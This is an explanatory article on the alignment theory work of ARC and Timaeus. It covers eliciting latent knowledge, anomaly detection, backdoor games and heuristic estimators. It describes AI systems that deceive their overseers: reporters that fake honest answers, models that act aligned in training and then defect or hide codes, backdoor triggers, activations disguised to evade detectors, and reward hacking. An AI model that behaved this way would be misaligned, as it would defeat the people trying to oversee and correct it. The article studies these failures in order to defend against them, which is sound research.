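# What small alignment theory nonprofits have produced: the records of ARC and Timaeus

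## The two organisations and what they set out to do

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that try to do what people intend. Most work on it is experimental. Researchers train a system, test how it behaves, and adjust the training. A few small nonprofits have tried mathematics instead, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in Berkeley, and Timaeus, which grew out of a collaboration with mathematicians in Melbourne.

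Paul Christiano started the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on his own. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021), published on 27 April, introduced ARC as a nonprofit for "intent alignment", meaning the training of models that try to be helpful and honest. By early 2022 he had one research colleague, Mark Xu. In *ARC is hiring!* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), the two said they aimed to develop strategies that would keep working however far machine learning was scaled up and however the resulting models worked internally.

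That is a very strong demand, and it explains the unusual method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its researchers drop an algorithm as soon as they can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail, so they can reject most ideas on paper. They acknowledge that they may miss strategies that exploit some structure real models happen to have. They first worked on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it holds, even where humans cannot check the answer. They then moved to explaining mathematically why a model produces the outputs it does. ARC also housed a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, which is now a separate organisation, METR, with its own record. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there, mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract even among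 AI safety groups.

Timaeus grew out of singular learning theory, a field of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe that deals with statistical models in which many settings of the internal numbers give the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed applying it to alignment. Jesse Hoogland, one of the leaders of Timaeus, credits him with the agenda in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024). In July 2023, after a first meeting of the two research communities, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) to study how structure forms inside a model while it trains, much as a developmental biologist studies an embryo to understand the adult. Timaeus launched that October to carry out the programme.

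### Networks, training and sampling

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights, or parameters. The multilayer perceptron is about the plainest kind of network, and much of ARC's recent mathematics concerns it. Each layer receives a list of numbers $h$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, and applies some simple bend to every entry, for instance replacing negative numbers with zero:

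$$h_{\text{next}} = \max(0, W h).$$

Training usually starts from random weights. The loss, $L(\theta)$, measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ performs on the training examples. Gradient descent reduces the loss in many small steps, each in the direction in which it falls fastest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Generalisation is how the network then behaves on inputs outside its training set. Developers choose the data and the loss, but nobody writes the procedure that ends up in the weights, and for a large network nobody knows how to read it off them.

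Interpretability is the attempt to do that reading. Most interpretability researchers want an explanation, even a partial one, that a person can follow. ARC instead wants a complete explanation in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to predict what the network does. This explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable to humans.

Both groups worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, then stops when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

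The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on $N$ random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outputs, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs. This holds however complicated the network is, which makes sampling hard to beat. But it does badly on rare events. If an event has a small probability $p$, then $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{p}$ and the error as a fraction of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so a decent estimate needs far more than $1/p$ runs. If $N$ runs produce no failures, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate on that kind of input is probably below about $3/N$.

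### Why testing might not be enough

ARC and Timaeus share the premise that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. RESI, a newer theory nonprofit whose founders come partly from cryptography, states this premise plainly. ARC and Timaeus develop it differently.

ARC's version starts from rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple training scheme in which a detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer searches for the kinds of input that cause the most catastrophes and trains the model to cause fewer. Both steps require an estimate of the catastrophe rate. Suppose the detector labels an output catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The rate is then $10^{-18}$, and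 estimating it by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with around 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

The shortcut works only because the conditions are known to be independent. ARC calls the example simplistic, and the hard part is finding such structure in a network nobody designed. Hilton points out that failures too rare to show up in one set of inputs can become much more likely when the inputs change, which is a reason to study even an event with odds of one in $10^{18}$. The model that waits for 2032, for example, has a negligible failure rate until that year.

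Training on test results is another concern. Christiano (2026) argues in *Returning to ARC* that if developers penalise the bad behaviour they can see, they may end up with models that simply try harder to avoid the penalty. A model with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. A mechanistic explanation of why a model does well in training might distinguish such a model from an aligned one, because it could predict when the good behaviour would stop. Nobody has such an explanation at present. For example, Christiano notes that nobody can derive how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem from how the model works, though anyone can measure it.

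His argument assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. ARC's founder also gives only a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so ARC is preparing for a failure he considers unlikely.

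Timaeus's argument is about training data more than rare events. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, says that data shapes the structures inside a network and that those structures determine how it behaves once people use it. The usual measurements miss differences at both steps. Two networks can reach the same loss through different internal structures, and they can behave identically on the training data but differently in the world, as an aligned model and a deceptive one would. No score on the training data distinguishes them, so Timaeus studies the internal structure and the history that produced it.

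Hoogland supports the case for theory with a story about steam engines. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and some decades later thermodynamics explained what the engineers had been dealing with. I'd read the moral a little differently from him, one might say, since the practical rules came first and the theory arrived

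 too late for the early boilers. That order of events is awkward for anyone who hopes theory will arrive before very powerful AI does.

### Timeline to December 2026

The ARC entries up to 2024 follow the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024).

- April 2021: Christiano announces ARC.
- Early 2022: ARC, with two researchers, is recruiting on the strength of its report on eliciting latent knowledge.
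- Late 2022: ARC turns to heuristic arguments, which are reasoned but unproven estimates, and to detecting outputs that look normal but have an unusual internal cause.
- July 2023: Hoogland and his co-authors publish the developmental interpretability agenda.
- October 2023: Timaeus launches.
- February 2024: Timaeus, now six people, reports its first results.
- October 2024: ARC reports experiments on estimating rare outputs of small language models.
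- 2025: ARC reorganises its research around one target, outperforming random sampling.
- First half of 2026: the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd open a public contest to improve on ARC's estimation algorithms.
- June 2026: researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launch Resolution, a larger nonprofit, at first under the name Sequent.
- August 2026: Christiano returns to lead ARC after a period in the US government.
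- September 2026: he joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation.
- October 2026: Resolution publishes a computer-checked version of resolution of singularities, a theorem on which singular learning theory relies, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports.
- November 2026: Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviews him as head of ARC. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

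### Evidence and yardsticks

The evidence on such a record consists of theorems and definitions, experiments, accounts of staff and money, and the judgement of outsiders.

A theorem can be true given its assumptions and still be irrelevant to real networks. Singular learning theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which evaluates every possible setting of a network's weights against the data, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* favourably, called the relation between the two a key missing piece. A conjecture can also be too imprecise to prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimate can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, but it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so researchers can so far settle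 only particular cases.

Experiments can show whether a prediction holds for the network tested, but not necessarily whether it holds for others. One of the first language models that Timaeus studied had 3 million parameters, while Christiano writes about models with trillions. How well a method appears to perform also depends on what it is compared with. In ARC's 2024 experiments, its method beat naive sampling but not a direct search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour.

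Funding and staff numbers indicate how much a group could attempt. A grant also shows that a funder believed in the work, usually before there were results. Outsiders can catch what insiders overlook, but in a field this small many of them have a stake in the work. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They included the leaders of Timaeus, so they were partly admitting this about their own work. They were also arguing for a bigger organisation.

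Four questions can help judge the two organisations. The simplest is whether each solved the problem it stated, and both have described what failure would look like. Timaeus's 2023 agenda centred on phase transitions, which are abrupt reorganisations of a network during training. Timaeus warned that these might prove too infrequent to matter, too frequent to sort through, too large to analyse in pieces, or too isolated to add up to an understanding of the whole network. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into better estimates. He adds that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it fails there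 is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Timaeus set out to run two tests of singular learning theory on networks where its predictions could have turned out wrong. The first was whether the theory's central quantities could be estimated at useful scale and its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure forms in phase transitions.

It also matters whether the method was extended to trained networks, and then to large ones. Random weights are easier to analyse mathematically, because training adds structure that an estimate has to account for. The algorithm Winer calls one of ARC's crown jewels has a guarantee on average over random settings of the weights, which doesn't establish how well it works on the particular weights that training produces.

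The last criterion is whether anyone else has used the work. Timaeus published a software package and ARC opened a contest, which made outside use possible but don't show that it happened. Timaeus set a stricter standard for itself in 2024, when its team wrote that its investments in basic science should be judged by what they contribute to alignment.

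## ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu published ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. It dealt only with the problem in its title, which they called ELK for short and thought was a good candidate for the hard core of alignment.

### The vault and its camera

ARC's example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI operates the locks and other machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage likely to follow. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, and the AI carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

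Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. But a sequence that keeps the diamond safe and one that covers the camera with a picture of the diamond can produce identical footage. Extra cameras would help until the AI found a sequence that fooled all of them. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards, so the difficulty is extracting that information.

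The obvious approach is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are confident of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and his co-authors imagined that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The two webs can differ a lot. A human has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor might have one for what occupies each point in space. An honest reporter, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" instead takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching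 it would believe. If $z$ is everything the predictor has worked out, $a$ is the sequence of actions and $v(z)$ is the predicted footage, then the two reporters are

$$R_{\text{direct}}(z) = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{sim}}(z) = H(v(z), a),$$

where $T$ is the translation and $H$ is the human's own reasoning. On every training example people can tell what happened, so $T(z) = H(v(z), a)$ and both reporters get the same loss. They disagree only when the tampering would fool a person, and the training set has no such examples because nobody could label them correctly. Labelling mistakes make matters worse, since the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so scores better than the honest reporter.

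### A proposal that fails

ARC's researchers approached the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, but the failure has to be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and its own predictions depend on the truth.

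The builder starts by trying to get better data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the footage truthfully. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It gets all of those examples right but still misses an attack that relies on physics nobody has discovered. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but gradient descent might acquire the same knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow, and ARC wanted a solution only slightly less efficient than ordinary training. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. ARC called the problem of matching the AI's concepts to people's "ontology identification", and couldn't tell whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

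The next idea was to penalise reporters for how they compute their answers. One version uses the order in which the predictor works things out. It has to settle what happens to the diamond before it can settle what the camera will show. A direct translator can therefore stop reading early, while a human simulator has to wait for the finished footage. So the builder adds a penalty for computation:

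$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on known answers} + \lambda\,(C_{\text{predictor}} + C_{\text{reporter}}).$$

Here $C_{\text{predictor}}$ is how much of the predictor's work the reporter relies on, $C_{\text{reporter}}$ is how much work the reporter does itself, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The second term stops the reporter from reading only the raw inputs and redoing all the predictor's work.

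The breaker's answer is a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera, so well that no one will ever notice, and steals the diamond only if the theft will go undetected. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor's computation already determines that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. A reporter could say "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty favours this reporter over the honest one if the shortcut ever saves time on the training data. In the robbery, it would then say "safe" before the diamond is taken.

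None of this shows how often real training would produce such a reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought penalties on computation gave honest reporters a real advantage, though they were not enough in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, described the report's main contribution as a collection of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

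### The prize

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for better ways to elicit latent knowledge. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covers the earliest entries, lists 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC received 197 proposals in all, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

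To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far, so each prize required ARC to find a new one. It did so for each of the prizewinning families of proposals it described. Sam Marks imagined a series of thefts in which a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers barely change between attempts, whereas a human simulator reports the theft until the screen becomes too fast to see, then abruptly reports that all is well. Marks proposed penalising such jumps. ARC replied that the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

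About half the prizewinners suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get that reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how much people working separately would converge. This is some evidence that ARC had covered the obvious ideas well, though a less obvious one might still work. The contest also drew in people who stayed with the subject, including Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, who is now ARC's vice president of research.

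### From honest answers to normal reasons

By late 2022 ARC had largely given up training a reporter directly. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts instead from the question of why the diamond appears on camera. In a training set with no tampering, the predicted image is stable for a usual reason, perhaps because the predictor simulates light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image is the same, but the usual explanation no longer holds because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag that case.

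Let $f(x)$ be some property of a model's output on input $x$, such as whether it predicts an undisturbed diamond. On a new input $x^*$, the detector measures how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in $f$ on the training data. It looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs are unremarkable, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

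ARC hoped the same detector would catch deceptive alignment. Its example is a model whose goal is to maximize paperclips. The model predicts videos accurately during training in order to survive, then gives false predictions once they would help a robot rebellion. Different mechanisms might produce the true and false predictions, and a detector could tell them apart. Whether this works depends largely on how finely one divides mechanisms, because on a coarse enough description the model always does whatever gets it the most paperclips.

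The plan needs a formal definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since no one expects to prove that a large network's weights give rise to something like object permanence. ARC hoped to use heuristic arguments instead, its own theory of reasoned but unproven estimates. It would also need a way to work out which parts of an explanation account for a particular output, and an algorithm for finding explanations. ARC thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible by any method.

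For the middle step it had a sketch. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, which occur in the training data with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and suppose the developers are confident that the bad reasons have a total probability below $\varepsilon$. Then any set $S$ of reasons with

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

could be the full set of good ones. If any such set fails to account for a new case, the detector raises an alarm.

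This method can be too cautious. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, a new defence that stops a robber is as unfamiliar as a hacked camera, and the detector flags both. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors read normally for the same reason, that the diamond is still there, while a robber who tampers with them has to fool each one. ARC set this idea aside until it had a working definition of explanation.

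### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for anomaly detection, because the experimenter knows exactly which inputs set off the abnormal mechanism. In 2024 it published a mathematical treatment. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

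1. The attacker picks a function $f$, which answers 0 or 1 to each input, from some class $\mathcal{F}$, along with a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

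The defender has a chance of telling the two cases apart because the trigger is chosen at random in the second step. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is: the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. So the defender wins reliably when the backdoor affects far fewer than one in $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ inputs. The winning strategy is to learn a fresh function from a small random sample of the suspect function's behaviour. A small sample will probably miss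 the altered inputs, so the fresh function tends to give the original answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote and compares the result with the answer the suspect function gave.

That strategy takes exponential time, so the paper also considers defenders with realistic computing power. It shows that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions efficiently, a defender can also protect that class efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of moderate size. The proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker can use it to hide a change to the program's output on a single input.

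Decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until they reach a leaf, are the encouraging case for detecting backdoors. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{40}$. A random input reaches a leaf 20 or more tests deep with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. At the trigger, the depths of the leaves in the original and altered trees must add up to at least 40, since otherwise the trees would disagree on too many inputs. The original leaf is almost certainly shallower than 20, so the altered one is deeper than 20. Flagging every leaf at depth 20 or more therefore catches nearly every backdoor and rarely raises a false alarm.

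This defence examines how the function computed its answer, without running the function on any other inputs. ARC wants this kind of defence for neural networks, but extending it is hard. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula that defeats one possible check, which flags any input that gives some part of the formula a rare combination of values. On random inputs, every part of Read's formula receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

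The theorems are solid, but the analogy with deceptive alignment is weaker, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A deceptive model need not use a randomly chosen trigger, and defences based on learning are unsatisfying when the worry is that learning produced the deception. The negative result relies on cryptographic obfuscation, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce, although trained networks are already hard to read. Developers can also watch a network train. In the paper's construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily find the trigger. ARC's Mike Winer gives a similar reason for its current plan to record structure as training adds it to the weights.

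### Experiments by other groups

Other researchers took up the problem faster than they took up ARC's worst-case method. The research group EleutherAI started a project on it, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the experiments that followed. Burns and colleagues found that language models represent the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable. Mallen and Belrose then used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to recover correct answers from the internal activity of "quirky" models even when the models' outputs were wrong. *Split Personality Training* itself trains a second persona in a model to reveal what the main one leaves out.

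Anomaly detection has had a more mixed record. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a test on quirky models by EleutherAI researchers, found that detectors worked well on some tasks but none worked on all of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the method needs better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms, because current tools pick out active features instead. This is close to the gap ARC had identified in 2022. As *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes, experimenters have shown that an adversary can disguise a model's internal activity to get past detectors, a practical result related to the obfuscation theorem.

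Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. Of the ways they compared to elicit the secret, the most effective was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. Their co-author Samuel Marks of Anthropic is the Sam Marks who won ARC's prize for the proposal about sudden jumps. *MechELK* (2026) uses model internals and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

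In experiments like these, researchers can check the answer, often because they planted it, whereas the hard case in ARC's report is one where no human can check it. ARC wrote in 2022 that existing models did not pose hard instances of ELK, which was one reason it recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection instead.

Work on the original problem continued in 2026. ARC had no formal definition of what a model "knows" and relied on clear-cut examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions depend on its information and goals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps ARC's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. Its method trains a model under labeled evaluators of varying quality, then asks the model to behave as it would for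 an ideal evaluator. ARC received similar proposals in 2022 and objected that a model could learn how each real evaluator behaves and still act unpredictably when given a label that no real evaluator ever had. Experiments could show whether that happens in practice, but they would not meet ARC's worst-case standard.

ARC has moved away from the subject. In his 2026 account, Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the group's plan. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its developers did not intend. But nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set it aside while they try to understand why models achieve a low loss at all.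 In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects that explanations will let developers train a model on the causes of good results as well as on the results. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks finding explanations will probably be the bottleneck.

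## ARC's theory of heuristic arguments

Heuristic arguments are ARC's substitute for proofs about large networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes the idea from mathematicians, who use such arguments informally when they have good reason to believe something they can't prove.

Under the presumption of independence, one estimates $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ when nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related. The standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Among integers up to a large number $N$, about one in $\ln N$ is prime. Calculating how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is extremely hard, but if the two events were independent, the probability would be $1/\ln^2 N$, and there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs below $N$.

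The guess stands until someone notices a relation between the events it treats as independent. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random integer. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also rule out an estimate entirely. Assuming independence predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

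Fermat's last theorem is a good test of heuristic arguments because the answer is known. For $n > 2$, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. A simple heuristic argument gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for $n=4$, 0.14% for $n=5$ and 0.005% for all higher powers together. For $n=3$, it predicts a solution with probability 1, and about three solutions among numbers up to a million, but there are none. The estimate fails because of an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. ARC hopes to explain neural networks the same way, by finding the overlooked structure whenever an estimate fails.

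Christiano and his co-authors guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the open problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They warned against taking that figure too seriously because, without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, it is hard to know how often one could argue just as convincingly for something false.

### What an estimator should do

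ARC's heuristic estimator is the counterpart of a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. The estimator is an efficient program $\mathbb{G}$ that takes a formally defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, then outputs a best guess $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. It always gives an answer, even with no arguments. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the ones it is given.

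Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted such a program to have six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number $c$ is $c$.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of a sum is the sum of the separate estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who can prove that $X$ is never negative can also write an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at or above zero, whatever other arguments the program receives.
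- **Irrelevant arguments** make no difference.
- **Repeating or reordering** arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument relates $X$ to $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of the separate estimates.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal because "irrelevant" and "relates" are not defined here. The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

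An estimator can easily fail to be linear. Suppose it guesses the midpoint between the best bounds anyone has proved, and $A$ and $B$ are complicated quantities that each equal 0 or 1. It then guesses 1/2 for $AB$, where 1/4 would be sensible. It also guesses 1/2 for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four guesses add up to 2, but a linear estimator's would add up to 1, because exactly one of the four products equals 1.

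ARC's best candidate estimator was cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics through a computation step by step. In its crudest form it tracks only averages. For example, a circuit with random input bits might output 1 only when "$x_1$ and $x_2$" and "$x_2$ and $x_3$" are both true. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so the crude estimate of the average output is 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both conditions use $x_2$. Tracking correlations fixes this error, but a large computation has too many to track. An argument can therefore list the correlations that matter, and the estimator treats the others as zero.

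That presumption is where the trouble starts. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the estimator knows that the covariance of $X$ with $Y$ is 0.9, and that of $Y$ with $Z$ is also 0.9, but hasn't computed the covariance of $X$ with $Z$. Setting the missing number to zero gives

$$\mathbb{G}\big((X - 2Y + Z)^2\big) = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2.$$

A square can't have a negative average, and the proof is one line long. A natural repair in this case is to guess $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the missing covariance, which gives 0.42. For relations among more than two variables, the authors knew of no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative estimate with zero throws away the information that produced the estimate, and a simple version also breaks linearity. Cumulant propagation has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Nobody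 has proved that the six properties are incompatible, so finding a method with all of them was an open problem in 2022, and ARC made it a priority.

Heuristic arguments also differ from proofs in that a valid one can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown quantities each equal $+1$ or $-1$, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that one of them is $+1$, the estimate rises to 1. But if the other two are $-1$, the true sum is $-1$ and the error has doubled. Anyone who chooses which facts to reveal can therefore skew the estimate on purpose. Letting two opponents argue doesn't always help. If a third of the unknown terms equal 2 and the rest equal $-1$, the side arguing for a high total can reveal a 2 on every turn, while the other side can only answer with a $-1$. ARC thought the problem was confined to badly behaved quantities, and wrote that a general version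 would call the whole project into question. The problem is serious for alignment because the arguments might come from an untrusted AI.

### Unpredictable errors

Many bad estimators could still satisfy the six properties, so ARC looked for further constraints. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

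The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, each is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. The first argument shows that the sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. After all twenty arguments the estimate is 78, which is exact. Before reading each argument, the estimator could not predict whether the argument would raise or lower the estimate.

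The paper expresses this as *iterated estimation*. If $\Pi'$ is a subset of the arguments in $\Pi$, then

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In words, the best guess at a future, better-informed estimate is the present estimate. The same rule holds for ordinary expected values in probability theory. A more demanding property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the estimator can't see a correlation between its error on $Y$ and any estimate it has already made of another quantity $X$. Let $e_Y$ be the error that remains in the estimate of $Y$ after all the arguments in $\Pi$, and let $\hat{X}$ be an estimate of $X$ from some subset of them. Then for every subset $\Pi'$ of $\Pi$,

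$$\mathbb{G}\big(e_Y\,\hat{X} \mid \Pi'\big) = 0.$$

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$ would improve the estimate of $Y$.

Both conditions are attractive, but neither is much help in building anything. They concern what the estimator predicts about its own output, so one can't check even the simplest case without knowing the estimator's code. An estimator might also cheat by recognising questions about itself and giving the required answer. The authors therefore tried an "objective" version, which asks that errors average out over a known distribution of problems. An estimate $f(Y)$ is accurate with respect to some easily computed predictor $X$ if

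$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

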